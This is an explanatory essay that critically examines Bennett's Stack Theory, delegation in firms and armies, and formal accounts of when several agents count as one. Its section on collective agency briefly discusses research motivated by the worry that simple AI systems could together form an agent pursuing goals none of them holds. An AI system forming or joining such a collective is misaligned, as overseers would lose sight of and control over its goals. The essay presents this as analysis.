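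They also did better when they failed to recover the whole set. On average they recovered 74 to 98 per cent of the correct strings, depending on the setting, compared with 48 to 93 per cent for the shortest.

It is harder to say how far this counts against simplicity in general, because the experiments measured a policy's length only by the number of programs in it. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) uses a fuller measure, which adds the length of the message needed to state a hypothesis to the length needed to state the examples once the hypothesis is known. The second part would probably not separate Bennett's candidates, because all correct policies permit the same outputs for the known inputs. The first part is −log₂ P(h), where P(h) is the probability assigned to the hypothesis beforehand. If weak policies were assigned a high probability, their messages would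 be short, and the policy with the shortest message could be the weakest. The experiments therefore don't count against every form of compression.

Bennett could answer that this flexibility is the problem with simplicity, because an observer can make almost any policy look simple by choosing a suitable code, whereas weakness depends on the vocabulary that a body really has. This is a fair point when we know the body's vocabulary. In practice, though, the person who models the body has to choose the vocabulary, and that choice can change a policy's weakness. Policies a and c each describe half of the track, and each has a weakness of 2. Adding the program {3} to the vocabulary raises the weakness of c to 4 and leaves that of a at 2, although the track has not changed.

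The 2026 paper extends the work from small logic problems to neural networks. It uses Explorative Modeling, a training method in which a model produces several candidate outputs for each example and learns only from the closest. Bennett trained pools of candidate models and selected from each pool in two ways, by performance on held-out data and by measured freedom. Selection by freedom did better on the broader task in 29 of 30 cases. However, this method also had access to unlabelled inputs from the broader task, which may explain part of its advantage. Bennett also notes that the measure is limited because a model can permit many outputs and still produce the same one nearly every time.

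*A Formal Theory of Optimal Learning with Experimental Results* (2025), a short summary of Bennett's doctoral thesis, claims that his theory gives the optimal use of both energy and examples. The definitions above contain no term for energy, and the arithmetic experiments did not measure it. The experiments also used only one layer, so they tested the preference for weak policies but not the stack of layers.

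### One policy for all the parts

So far each layer has had a single policy, but the cells in an organ each have their own task. For Bennett, the cells have a common identity if some policy is correct for all of them at once. He writes the set of correct policies for a task α as Π_α. For an organ ω made of two cells, α₁ and α₂, the shared policies are

Π_ω = Π_α₁ ∩ Π_α₂

All three tasks use the same vocabulary, because the cells are still there whether or not we call them an organ.

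Suppose two motors move the cart. The left motor handles the left half of the track, with input a and correct output ab. The right motor handles the right half, with input c and correct output bc. The correct policies are b and ab for the left motor, and b and bc for the right. Only b is correct for both, so the pair has a collective identity, and its policy is to keep the cart in the middle. Neither motor's task covers the whole middle, since one aims for position 2 and the other for position 3. The example also shows why Bennett thinks weak policies help parts cooperate. The stricter policies, ab and bc, each suit one motor but exclude what the other has to do.

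The definition therefore allows one kind of division of labour, in which parts follow the same policy but respond to different inputs. Similarly, cells in an animal share a genome but develop differently depending on the signals they receive.

The definition has trouble with parts that must do different things at the same time. To bend an arm, the biceps contracts while the triceps relaxes. Let s be the signal to bend, x the contraction of the biceps and y the relaxation of the triceps, and suppose that all three can be true together. The biceps has done its job if the output includes x, so its correct outputs are sx and sxy. The triceps has done its job if the output includes y, so its correct outputs are sy and sxy. The correct policies are then x and sx for the biceps, and y and sy for the triceps. No policy is on both lists, so under the definition the two muscles have no collective identity,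 even though they bend the arm together.

The obvious joint policy, xy, produces the right movement but fails the definition, because it excludes sx, which is still a correct output for the biceps on its own. One could narrow both tasks so that only sxy is correct, but the biceps's task would then specify what the triceps should do, and the parts would no longer have separate goals to combine. It seems better to require the parts' policies to be compatible rather than identical. Each muscle could then follow its own policy, and the pair would count as working together because x and y can both be true. This would change the theory, however, and any result about how easily parts find a common policy would need a new proof.

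The shared-policy condition also appears in the January 2026 paper's account of lab-grown cells that learned to play the video game Pong. Bennett describes the designer's job as choosing an interface that restricts the cells enough to make them play, but not so much that no shared policy remains.

### Finite vocabularies, given tasks and no clock

Stack Theory assumes that every vocabulary is finite, because a bounded physical system can hold only a finite amount of information. This makes counting easy, but the heat of a radiator or the angle of an arm varies continuously. For such cases, Bennett replaces the count of completions with a measure of their total volume. Someone then has to choose the measure, much as they would choose the vocabulary in the finite case.

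The formal part of the theory also takes the task at each layer as given, just as the radiator equations take the target g as given. The abstractor determines what an upper layer can do, but not which of those things count as correct. In the second layer above, "choose position 2" was an extra assumption, and "choose position 3" would have fitted the same lower policy. Bennett interprets the tasks of living things as selection pressures, and in his thesis he traces them to how the changing world preserves some things and destroys others. For a machine, a designer supplies the tasks.

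The lack of explicit time limits which tasks can be written. A completion keeps everything in the statement it completes, and all of it must be true in the same state. Even if the vocabulary had a program {1}, a task with the input "the cart is at 1" and the output "the cart is at 2" could not be written, because no state makes both true. Bennett acknowledges that he is concerned with whether a system arrives where it should, not with how it gets there, and he suggests sequences of tasks as a future extension.

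One can add time to the states by making each state a pair of positions, one before and one after. This gives 16 states, and a task can require the cart to end at position 2 wherever it started. This captures plasticity, which could not be described with four states. Describing persistence would require at least a third position in each state, so that a push could come between the cart's arrival and its return.

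## Does adaptability at the top depend on freedom lower down?

In the cart example, a lower layer that followed the strict policy ab did its own task perfectly but left the layer above only position 2. Bennett turns this observation into a theorem, the Law of the Stack, and concludes from it that living things adapt more efficiently than computers because their lower levels can adapt, while engineers freeze the lower levels of a machine. The theorem is correct but much weaker than this conclusion. Studies of firms and government offices provide better support for delegation.

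### The Law of the Stack

Take two neighbouring layers. The lower layer follows a policy with weakness w, so w is the number of completions that the policy leaves open. The upper layer has a task with utility ε and |O| correct outputs. The law is

ε + |O| ≤ 2^w

Utility is the weakness of the weakest correct policy minus the number of correct outputs, so adding that number back leaves only the weakness. The law therefore limits how weak a correct policy can be at one layer, given how weak the policy in the layer below is.

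The proof is a matter of counting. Every completion of an upper-layer policy is a statement of the upper layer, so the policy's weakness cannot exceed the number of statements there. A statement is a set of programs, and n programs form 2^n sets, including the empty one. The upper layer therefore has at most 2^n statements, and fewer if some of its programs cannot be true together. The abstractor makes these programs from the completions of the lower policy, one from each, and completions that are true in the same states give the same program. So n is at most w, and

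weakness of upper policy ≤ number of upper statements ≤ 2^n ≤ 2^w

For the cart's two lower policies, the numbers are as follows.

| Lower policy | Weakness | Ceiling | Programs above | Statements above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b (stay in the middle) | 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| ab (stay at position 2) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The layer above b has six statements instead of eight because the cart cannot be at positions 2 and 3 at once. No policy with weakness 3 can give eight statements. Its three completions are the policy alone, the policy with one further program, and the policy with a different further program. These two programs must conflict, because otherwise the policy with both of them would be a fourth completion. The conflict removes two of the eight combinations.

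The ceiling is looser still for any task that rules out some outputs. The empty policy permits every output, so it is not correct for such a task. A correct policy must then contain at least one program, and all its completions must contain that program too, which halves the ceiling to 2^(w − 1). For b the ceiling is then 4, but the weakest non-empty policy above b has a weakness of only 3.

### Gains below the ceiling

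Bennett writes that higher utility at the upper layer "requires (at least)" a weaker policy at the lower one. The law implies this only when a gain in utility would raise the left side of the inequality above the ceiling. A smaller gain is sometimes possible without changing the lower policy.

With policy b at the bottom, the upper layer's earlier task of choosing position 2 whenever the cart is in the middle has a utility of 1, because its weakest correct policy has a weakness of 2 and there is one correct output. Suppose a designer replaces this task with one where the upper layer must also express {2, 3} whenever it expresses {2}. The weakest correct policy is then {2, 3}, which has a weakness of 3. There is still one correct output, so utility rises to 2, although nothing below the upper layer has changed.

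If the task stays fixed, utility can change only if the upper vocabulary changes. That requires a new lower policy, but the new policy need not be weaker. For example, if we replace the cart's program c with d = {2, 3, 4}, "anywhere except the left end", and give the lower layer the input ad and the correct output abd, then policies ab and bd are both correct, and each has two completions. Both completions of ab are true only at position 2, so they give the layer above a single program. One completion of bd is true at {2, 3} and the other at {2}, so they give it two programs. Switching from ab to bd therefore doubles the number of statements in the layer above, from two to four, while the lower layer's weakness stays at 2.

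A weaker lower policy can also fail to help. At the cart's second layer, the policy {2} has a weakness of 2, and the policy that combines {2} with {2, 3} has a weakness of 1. Choosing {2} raises the ceiling from 2 to 4, but both policies give the third layer the same single program.

The upper layer benefits from having many distinct programs to combine, and the weakness of the layer below sets only an upper limit on how many it gets. But more programs also make a correct policy harder to find, because the layer has to search more statements. Ten programs can form up to 1,024 statements, and twenty can form up to about a million. Bennett acknowledges this difficulty and, in *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), describes two opposing pressures on higher levels, one towards small vocabularies and the other towards weak policies. An organism that loosened its lower layers at every opportunity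 would respond only to the pressure towards weak policies.

### The free-energy corollary

Bennett combines the law with his result on free energy. If an organism treats all viable futures as equally good, the free energy of a policy is

F = log₂ V − log₂ K

where V is the number of viable futures and K is the number of those that the policy keeps open. By the law's counting argument, an upper-layer policy keeps at most 2^w statements open, so log₂ K is at most w and

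F ≥ log₂ V − w

Bennett concludes that free energy cannot fall below a certain level when the lower layers are frozen. For example, with 16 viable futures and a lower policy of weakness 3, the minimum seems to be 4 − 3 = 1 bit, however well the upper layer chooses its policy.

However, those numbers cannot occur together. The viable futures of the upper layer are statements of that layer, and a lower policy of weakness 3 allows at most eight statements. In general, V is at most 2^w, so log₂ V is at most w and the supposed floor on free energy is never above zero. Free energy in this setting is never negative anyway, because K counts some of the V futures and cannot exceed V, so the corollary as stated excludes nothing.

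The cart example leads to the same conclusion. If all six statements above b are viable, the floor is log₂ 6 − 3, or about −0.4. If both statements above ab are viable, it is log₂ 2 − 1 = 0. In either case, an upper layer with the empty policy keeps every viable future open, and its free energy is zero. Freezing the lower layer at ab removed futures from both V and K. Free energy defined this way measures the share of the remaining futures that a policy preserves, so a layer with almost no options can still achieve a perfect result.

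One possible repair is to count V in a richer vocabulary, such as the one at the bottom of the stack, where there could be far more than 2^w viable futures. But K would then have to be counted in that vocabulary too, and it could also exceed 2^w, because a single upper-layer statement can be compatible with many detailed futures. The inequality would no longer follow. Bennett's conclusion that delegation is "structurally necessary to minimise free energy" needs a different argument. The corollary checked here is from the January 2026 version of the paper, which Bennett revised again in February.

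### Is a weak policy the same as delegated control?

Bennett defines delegation as the depth to which a stack permits adaptation. The theorem counts the options that a policy leaves open. It has no term for adaptation, and the count doesn't depend on whether the policy can change or who chooses among the options.

A layer can be weak even if it is fixed or entirely obedient. If an engineer built policy b into the cart's frame so that it could never change, the policy's weakness would still be 3. Soldiers who would carry out any order leave their general with the most options, and therefore the highest ceiling, although they decide nothing themselves. By this count, obedient parts are as good as autonomous ones.

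The ability to adapt also lets a layer choose among correct policies. If the upper layer later needs position 3, it fails if the lower layer is stuck at ab but succeeds if the lower layer can move to b. This is a better argument for adaptation than the theorem, but it depends on the lower layer changing in a useful direction, which requires some signal about what the upper layer needs.

Delegation between people, or between programs, also involves matters that a count of options leaves out. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) lists what must carry over when one software agent delegates a goal to another: authority, budget, constraints, provenance (a record of where things came from), accountability and revocation. It treats the rules for passing these on as an open question. Weakness covers the constraints at most. A manager with wide discretion but no budget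 has many options only on paper, and two firms can give their managers the same options even if only one firm can withdraw that power.

Bennett suggests that the law might formally justify subsidiarity, the principle that higher levels should coordinate lower ones instead of taking over what the lower ones can do adequately. But the theorem includes no measure of how well a lower level performs. He also proposes experiments. In one, the researcher would vary how many decisions the members of a simulated collective make locally as its surroundings suddenly change. Another would compare learning systems that share a top-level objective but differ in which lower layers can change. He offers his military and economic examples as aids to intuition, not as evidence for the theorem.

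### Local knowledge

Friedrich Hayek made the classic argument for delegation in an economy in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that a central planner lacks much of the knowledge a good plan needs. Some of that knowledge is scientific and could in principle be gathered in one place, but much of it concerns particular circumstances, as when a shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty. By the time such facts reached a planning office as statistics, they would have lost most of their detail, and many would be out of date. Hayek thought this mattered because economic problems arise from change, and if nothing changed, a plan made once would keep working.

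People who decide locally still have to coordinate with everyone else, and Hayek argued that prices let them do this. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it. They don't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

Bennett cites Hayek in support of delegation, but their arguments have different grounds. Hayek argues that people at the bottom should decide because they know things that people at the top do not. Stack Theory does not represent who knows what, and Bennett accepts that it would need to include time and the accumulation of resources to describe an economy. Hayek's argument is also harder to apply inside an organisation. A platoon deciding whether to hold a bridge has no prices to guide it, so something else must keep its decision in line with everyone else's.

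### Mission command in Bosnia

In an army that uses mission command, the commander's intent plays this role. Bennett's example is Nordbat 2, a Swedish-led battalion that served with the United Nations in Bosnia in the early 1990s. Its units broke with peacekeeping convention, adapted to local conditions and were quick to return fire. Bennett describes them as substantially more effective than the Dutch forces in the region, who followed stricter rules.

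This comparison is weak evidence. The Nordic battalion had Danish tanks, while the Dutch battalion at Srebrenica was lightly armed and surrounded by stronger forces, so the two would probably have fared differently under the same doctrine.

The case is more useful as an illustration of what delegation involves. The Swedish political scientist Tony Ingesson describes in *Trigger-Happy, Autonomous, and Disobedient* (2017) how the battalion's first commander, when his own government tried to restrain him, had his radio operator pretend that the link to Stockholm was down until it was too late to stop him. People who approve of what the battalion did can call this initiative, but from the government's point of view, an officer was using delegated power to escape control. He had the same number of options under either description.

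### What delegation costs

Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal is whoever hands over a task, and the agent, in this usage, is whoever carries it out. The agent usually knows more about the task than the principal does and wants something slightly different. When the result is poor, the principal cannot easily tell bad luck from lack of effort.

Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson measured one such difference in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (2008). An estate agent who keeps 1.5 per cent of the sale price gains only $150 by holding out for another $10,000, so she has little reason to wait for a better offer. When she sells her own house, she keeps nearly all of the increase. Levitt and Syverson compared the two situations in nearly 100,000 home sales in the Chicago area. After they allowed for differences between the houses, agents' own homes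 sold for about 3.7 per cent more than their clients' and stayed on the market about nine and a half days longer. The gap was larger where agents had a greater information advantage. This complicates a simple reading of Hayek, because the local knowledge that makes someone worth delegating to also makes it easier for that person to take advantage.

Delegating to several managers at once has further costs for a firm. The managers may duplicate work, as when two plants each develop their own accounting software, and their decisions may not fit together. To weigh these costs against the value of local knowledge, suppose a firm has two plants. The right level of output at each differs from the yearly plan by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation s, independently of the other plant. Each plant's loss equals the square of its error in output, so if headquarters sticks to the plan,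 each plant loses s² on average.

If the plant managers decide instead, they see the local conditions, but each prefers a level that is too high by m, which costs m² per plant. Their decisions also drift apart. The squared difference between them averages 2s², and if each unit of it costs the firm k, this adds ks² per plant. Let D be the cost per plant of duplicated work. Delegation is then the better choice if

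m² + D < (1 − k)s²

With m = 3, D = 1 and k = 1/4, the left side is 10. The firm should delegate in a turbulent market with s = 4, where the right side is 12, but headquarters should keep control in a calm one with s = 2, where it is 3. If k rises to 1/2, the right side in the turbulent market falls to 8, so headquarters should keep control there too. Once k reaches 1, delegation is never better, however turbulent the market. The managers in this sketch ignore each other, whereas real managers could reduce the mismatch by talking.

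### Firms in the Great Recession

A recession could push such a calculation either way. Turbulence makes local information more valuable, which raises s. But a recession can also require dismissing staff or closing a plant, and a plant manager may be reluctant to do that to her own, which raises m. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues call the first view "localist" and the second "centralist", and test them against each other in *Turbulence, Firm Decentralization, and Growth in Bad Times* (2021).

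They used two large datasets, one on firms in ten countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and one on establishments in the United States. The international data come from the World Management Survey, whose interviewers ask plant managers how much they can invest without approval from headquarters, and who decides on hiring, new products and marketing. The researchers used measures of decentralisation from before the 2008 crisis, so a firm's response to the crisis could not affect them. They then compared how firms performed in sectors that the crisis hit to different degrees. They judged how hard a sector was hit partly by the growth of exports and partly by whether its products were durable, since people can easily postpone buying a car in a recession, but not food.

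Aghion and colleagues found that, in the sectors that suffered most, firms that had delegated more power to plant managers outperformed centralised ones and were more likely to survive. Two direct measures of turbulence, the rate at which products came and went and the volatility of share prices, also supported the localist view. The pattern held up when the researchers considered two other explanations, managers' fear of bankruptcy and a change in the cost of coordination.

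Because the comparison is between harder-hit and less affected sectors, the result cannot be explained simply by decentralised firms performing better in general. But firms were not randomly assigned to be decentralised, so the result could still come from some other trait that decentralised firms share and that helps particularly in a slump, such as trust between managers and staff. In the 2017 working paper, Aghion and colleagues estimated that differences in decentralisation account for about 15 per cent of the differences between countries in growth after the crisis. This estimate requires extrapolating a long way from the performance of firms to that of whole economies, and the abstract of the published article no longer includes it.

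The study supports Hayek's argument more directly than it supports the Law of the Stack. It links the advantage of delegation to turbulence, as one would expect if delegation helps because it uses local knowledge, whereas the law does not depend on how fast the world is changing. Aghion and colleagues also conclude that decentralisation "will be suboptimal in many environments", although it seems to help the average firm in bad times.

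### An experiment with procurement officers

Randomised experiments on delegation are rarer. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Oriana Bandiera, Michael Best, Adnan Khan and Andrea Prat, 2021) reports one run with the government of Punjab, Pakistan, on 600 officials who buy supplies for public offices. These officials normally need approval from a monitor whose job is to prevent waste and corruption. The researchers split the officials at random into four groups. One group received some of the monitor's authority, another was offered bonuses for good performance, a third got both and the fourth got neither.

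Greater authority alone reduced the prices the officials paid by 9 per cent, with no loss of quality. A simple principal–agent argument would imply higher prices, since officials with less supervision have more opportunity to waste money or take bribes. But the monitors were also agents with interests of their own, and greater authority produced the largest savings among officials whose monitors held up approvals until the end of the financial year. The bonuses had little effect overall, and worked only for officials whose monitors approved purchases promptly.

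## When do several agents count as one agent?

The procurement officers in Punjab and their monitors worked for one government, but the results of that experiment make more sense if we treat officers and monitors as separate agents, because some monitors delayed purchases that the government needed. In other cases, such as predicting a firm's prices, treating the group as a single agent works better.

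Dennett's intentional stance suggests, as a rough rule, that several agents count as one if treating them as one predicts their behaviour better than treating them separately. Two groups of researchers have tried to make this rule more exact. One uses causal models to check whether a simple model with one agent gives the same answers as a detailed model with several. The other starts from Friston's free energy principle and looks for a statistical boundary around the agents.

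### Causal models and their mechanisms

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which gives the variable's value in terms of other variables and chance. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, use the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse tries to go left or right, but the floor is icy. It ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75, and otherwise slides the other way. There is cheese in the right-hand square with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise in the left-hand one. The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. If it tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

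0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it tries to go left, the chance is 0.3.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding the equation that normally determines it. An experimenter who picks up the mouse and puts it in the left-hand square has intervened on its position. She can learn how the mouse's position affects the cheese, but not what the mouse is trying to do, because it had already chosen.

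To find that out, she has to change one of the equations and give the mouse time to notice. She might put the cheese on the left nine times out of ten for a few hundred trials. A "mechanised" causal model represents such changes by giving each original variable a second variable that stands for its equation. Here, these mechanism variables are how slippery the floor is, how the cheese is placed and the mouse's rule for choosing a direction. Mechanisms can depend on each other. A mouse that has learned that the cheese is usually on the left goes left, so its rule depends on how the experimenter places the cheese.

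Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A thermostat isn't one either, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on in the cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

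The same experiments can separate what an agent wants for its own sake from what it wants as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the slipperiness of the floor, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

### Agents and non-trivial agents

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Frederik Hytting Jørgensen, Sebastian Weichwald and Lewis Hammond extend these models to groups. They are mainly concerned that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with goals that none of them has.

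Their definition of an agent needs a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a standard of rationality. They mostly use best response, which means choosing a policy with the highest expected utility, given how everything else works. They call a setting of all the other mechanisms a context. A system is an agent, relative to a utility function and a standard of rationality, if its policy meets the standard in every context, including those that never occur.

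This definition is too broad. If a utility function gives every outcome the same number, every policy is a best response, so even the rock is an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts. This excludes the rock, but not a door hinge that rusts and sticks in a damp climate. The hinge behaves differently in two contexts, so with the same utility function it passes both parts of the definition. The definition would at least also have to require that the utility function rule out some responses.

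### Replacing a detailed model with a simple one

Suppose two taps fill a bath. A detailed model has a variable for each tap, while a simple one has only the total flow. The simple model correctly predicts how soon the bath will fill, because an extra litre a minute has the same effect from either tap. If one tap is hot and the other cold, the simple model cannot predict the temperature, because settings with the same total flow give different temperatures.

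Causal abstraction makes this comparison exact. It needs a translation from the variables and interventions of the detailed model to those of the simple one. We can then intervene in the detailed model and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it in the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the detailed one if both methods give the same probabilities for every intervention that the translation covers. It is a strong abstraction if every intervention on the simple model's mechanisms also corresponds to at least one intervention in the detailed model.

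On this view, several agents count as one if a single agent replaces them in some abstraction of the model that contains them.

### The actor and the critic

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is the actor–critic method, a common design in reinforcement learning. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, while the critic's depends on how close its prediction for the chosen action is to the reward that follows. Neither is maximising the true reward. The actor's utility doesn't fall if the critic's predictions are far too high, and a larger reward doesn't raise the critic's utility unless the prediction was also more accurate.

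Suppose the actor can pull a left or a right lever, which may turn on a light. The left lever turns it on with a probability of 0.2 and the right lever with a probability of 0.7. A reward of 1 follows with a probability of 0.9 if the light is on and 0.1 if it is off. The expected rewards are

left: 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

right: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

A well-trained critic predicts these values, and the actor pulls the right-hand lever. If someone reverses the rule, so that the reward usually comes when the light is off, the expected rewards become 0.74 for left and 0.34 for right. The critic changes its predictions, and the actor switches to the left-hand lever.

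The simple model leaves out the critic, its predictions and its errors. It contains one agent, which pulls whichever lever has the higher true expected reward. This agent also pulls the right lever at first and the left one after the change. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models agree for every setting of these probabilities, so the pair counts as one agent that maximises the true reward.

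This result answers a question that Kenton and colleagues had left open. Researchers already had a method for identifying what a single agent has an incentive to influence, by checking what lies on the path from its decision to its utility in a causal diagram. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned the method's reliability because one could plausibly draw an actor–critic system with the critic as its only agent. In that diagram, the state of the world (here, the light) and the reward are not on the path, so the method implies that the system is not trying to influence either, although it plainly is. Kenton and colleagues' procedure finds two agents, so the single-agent method does not apply. They remarked that a coarser diagram with one reward-seeking agent was also accurate and gave the expected answer, but they did not argue for this. The proof that the coarser diagram is an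 abstraction provides that argument.

The proof assumes that the critic is right about both levers, but the critic's own utility does not guarantee this. Suppose that, under the original rules, it correctly predicts 0.26 for the left lever but wrongly predicts 0.1 for the right one. The actor pulls the left lever, where the critic's prediction is already as good as it can be, so the critic's mistake about the right lever never lowers its utility. Neither part can do better by changing alone, yet the pair gets an expected reward of 0.26 when it could get 0.66. To count as a reward-maximiser, the pair needs some way to correct the critic about actions the actor would otherwise not take, such as having the actor occasionally try the other lever.

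The simple model also covers only some interventions. It has no variable for the critic, so it cannot represent what happens if an engineer adds 0.5 to the critic's prediction for the left lever. Under the original rules, that prediction would rise to 0.76 and the actor would pull the wrong lever. Describing the pair as one agent is adequate for someone who changes its surroundings, but someone who wants to repair or sabotage one of the parts has to treat them as two.

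### Why a shared goal is not enough

The actor and critic count as one agent although their goals differ. Jørgensen and colleagues also describe two agents that have exactly the same goal but don't count as one. Two friends want to meet at either a café or a station. Both value meeting at the café at 2, meeting at the station at 1 and missing each other at 0. If each expects the other to go to the station, each does best by going there too, so they may end up meeting there. A single agent that controlled both friends would always choose the café. The one-agent model therefore allows only one of the two outcomes that the two-agent model allows, so it is not an abstraction of that model.

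The result depends on how the friends reason. If each chooses as though the other will adapt to her choice, both go to the café, and the pair does count as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues call this first-mover rationality. Even then, the friends need to break ties in the same way. If both places were worth 2, the friends could pick different places, each expecting the other to follow, and miss each other.

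Kenton and colleagues' procedure cannot detect this failure, because it assumes from the start that decisions serving the same utility belong to one agent.

### What fixed parts rule out

Jørgensen and colleagues also give conditions under which a non-trivial agent cannot appear at the higher level. Suppose that the simple model is a strong abstraction of the detailed one, and that a variable in the simple model stands for the behaviour of a group of parts. This variable is not a non-trivial agent if every part follows a rule that stays the same whatever happens to the other mechanisms, and if the translation keeps every distinction in the information that the group responds to. This is because each part then responds to the same information in the same way in every context, so the group does too.

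The translation should keep every distinction, because losing one can make a fixed rule look like adaptation. Suppose a worker always presses a button when a blue light comes on and never when a red one does. A higher-level description might record only whether a light is on. If someone then replaces most of the red bulbs with blue ones, the worker seems to press the button more often in response to the same signal, as if she had adapted. Her rule has not changed, but the description omits the colour it depends on.

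The proposition doesn't apply to a group whose members adapt for their own purposes, as the actor and critic do. It also covers only changes in a rule, not changes in behaviour under a rule. A building full of thermostats has fixed parts and stays at 20 degrees in any weather. It is goal-directed by the tests of persistence and plasticity, although the proposition excludes it from the non-trivial agents. So a system whose parts all follow fixed rules may still push steadily towards some outcome.

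### Voting countries

To show how the test could work when a one-agent model is only approximately right, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Every citizen benefits from some pollution at home but is harmed by the world's total. The researchers reduced citizens' taste for pollution, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated each country's new pollution level.

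The detailed model treats every citizen as a player, while the simple one has only five, the countries. A country that emits q, when the world emits Q in total, has the utility

Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where A, B and D describe the country's preferences. If it chooses the best q while the other countries' levels stay fixed, then

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to predict how changes in the citizens' tastes translate into changes in the countries' preferences, and tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared its average error, summed over the five countries, with that of a baseline that predicted the same levels for every intervention.

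| Voting rule | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, citizens report their preferences, payments make honest reporting in their interest, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. A sum of the citizens' utility functions has the same form as the country's utility function, so here the country is exactly an agent, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect learning. Median voting fits nearly as well, but not exactly, because a change in the world's total can change which citizen is the median.

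Random dictatorship lets one randomly chosen citizen decide for each country. In any single draw, the country behaves exactly like an agent with that citizen's preferences. But the country's preferences can change from one draw to the next, and no model can predict a draw that hasn't happened yet. The poor result therefore does not mean that the country behaves irrationally.

The 88.6 per cent improvement is also hard to interpret as a degree of agency. The baseline cannot respond to interventions, so any model that learned their average effect would beat it. A fairer comparison would be with a network that predicts pollution directly from the citizens' tastes, without treating the countries as agents. Jørgensen and colleagues did not include one, and they present the simulation as a proof of concept.

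### Markov blankets

The free-energy account begins with a boundary. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens off the inside of a system from its outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about the inside tells us nothing more about the outside, and the reverse. In symbols,

P(outside | inside, blanket) = P(outside | blanket)

Suppose a guard in a windowless room has a thermometer that shows the outdoor temperature and a switch that controls an outdoor heater. If we already know the thermometer's reading and the switch's position, asking the guard what he believes will not improve our guess about the weather. The guard's blanket consists of the thermometer, a sensory variable through which the outside affects him, and the switch, an active variable through which he affects the outside.

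In an introduction for engineers, de Vries (2026), in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, derives the free energy principle from three assumptions. The system and its surroundings change partly at random, the long-run probabilities of their combined states stay constant, and the system has a Markov blanket. It follows that the system's internal and active variables tend to move towards more probable states. If s stands for the internal variables, u for the active ones and y for the sensory ones, then, apart from a circulating motion that leaves the probabilities unchanged,

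rate of change of (s, u) ∝ slope of log p(y, u, s)

A living fish, for example, is nearly always in water, so lying on the bank is an improbable state for it, and it tends to move in ways that get it back into the water.

Supporters of the theory interpret this as inference, in which the internal variables encode beliefs about the outside and the active variables bring about what the system expects. They call such a system an active inference agent. De Vries says this interpretation "is not forced by the dynamics themselves". The equation holds whether or not we interpret the internal variables as beliefs.

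### A blanket around several agents

Active inference agents can be parts of a larger one. De Vries gives the example of a team of football-playing robots, but a simpler one is two people in a rowing boat. One person looks out for rocks and calls "left" or "right", and the other rows with his back to the bow. The pair senses the sea through the lookout's eyes and acts on it through the rower's oars, so the eyes and oars form the pair's blanket. The calls and the rower's ears connect the two people to each other. Although the calls travel through air outside both people, they are internal to the pair, much as a thought is internal to a person who rows alone.

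De Vries gives three conditions for describing such a group as one agent:

- E1: The members influence each other only through their blankets. The lookout's thoughts affect the rower's only by way of what she says and he hears.
- E2: Each member updates its own state faster than the members affect each other. One can then average over the fast changes within each member and describe the group by a few slower variables, as an upper controller can ignore how a fast lower loop settles.
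- E3: The group as a whole has a steady state, so the probabilities of its combined states stay constant over time.

If all three hold, the group's internal and active variables obey the same equation as those of a single agent.

E1 is meant to guarantee a blanket around the group, but as de Vries states it, it doesn't. Suppose that people on the shore can also shout directions, and we know that the rower heard "left". If we then learn that the lookout was silent, we can infer that someone on the shore shouted. We have learned about the outside from the inside even though we already knew what the rower heard, so the pair has lost its blanket. To keep the blanket, members must communicate only through their senses and actions, and outsiders must be unable to use the same channel.

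A more general difficulty is that a system can lack a Markov blanket even when its inside and outside do not affect each other directly. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How Particular Is the Physics of the Free Energy Principle?*, found that only a narrow range of simple linear systems of this kind have one. In a reply, Conor Heins and Lancelot Da Costa agreed that the absence of direct influence does not guarantee a blanket, and worked out when it does for systems whose states follow a normal distribution. They conjectured that large systems with few connections will usually have at least an approximate blanket. If they are right, the account could still work for organisms and large firms, but researchers would have to check for the blanket instead of inferring it from which parts affect each other directly.

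### Two simulations of groups

Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021), in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*, simulated pairs of agents looking for food on a ring of 60 cells. The agents have to infer their position from a chemical signal, which one senses well and the other hardly at all. Food is in three places. One attracts both agents, and the other two attract only one agent each.

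The researchers gave the weaker agent what they call theory of mind, the ability to learn about its own position from its partner's movements. Separately, they gave both agents goal alignment, which made them ignore their private targets. They ran each of the four combinations, with and without each feature, 180 times.

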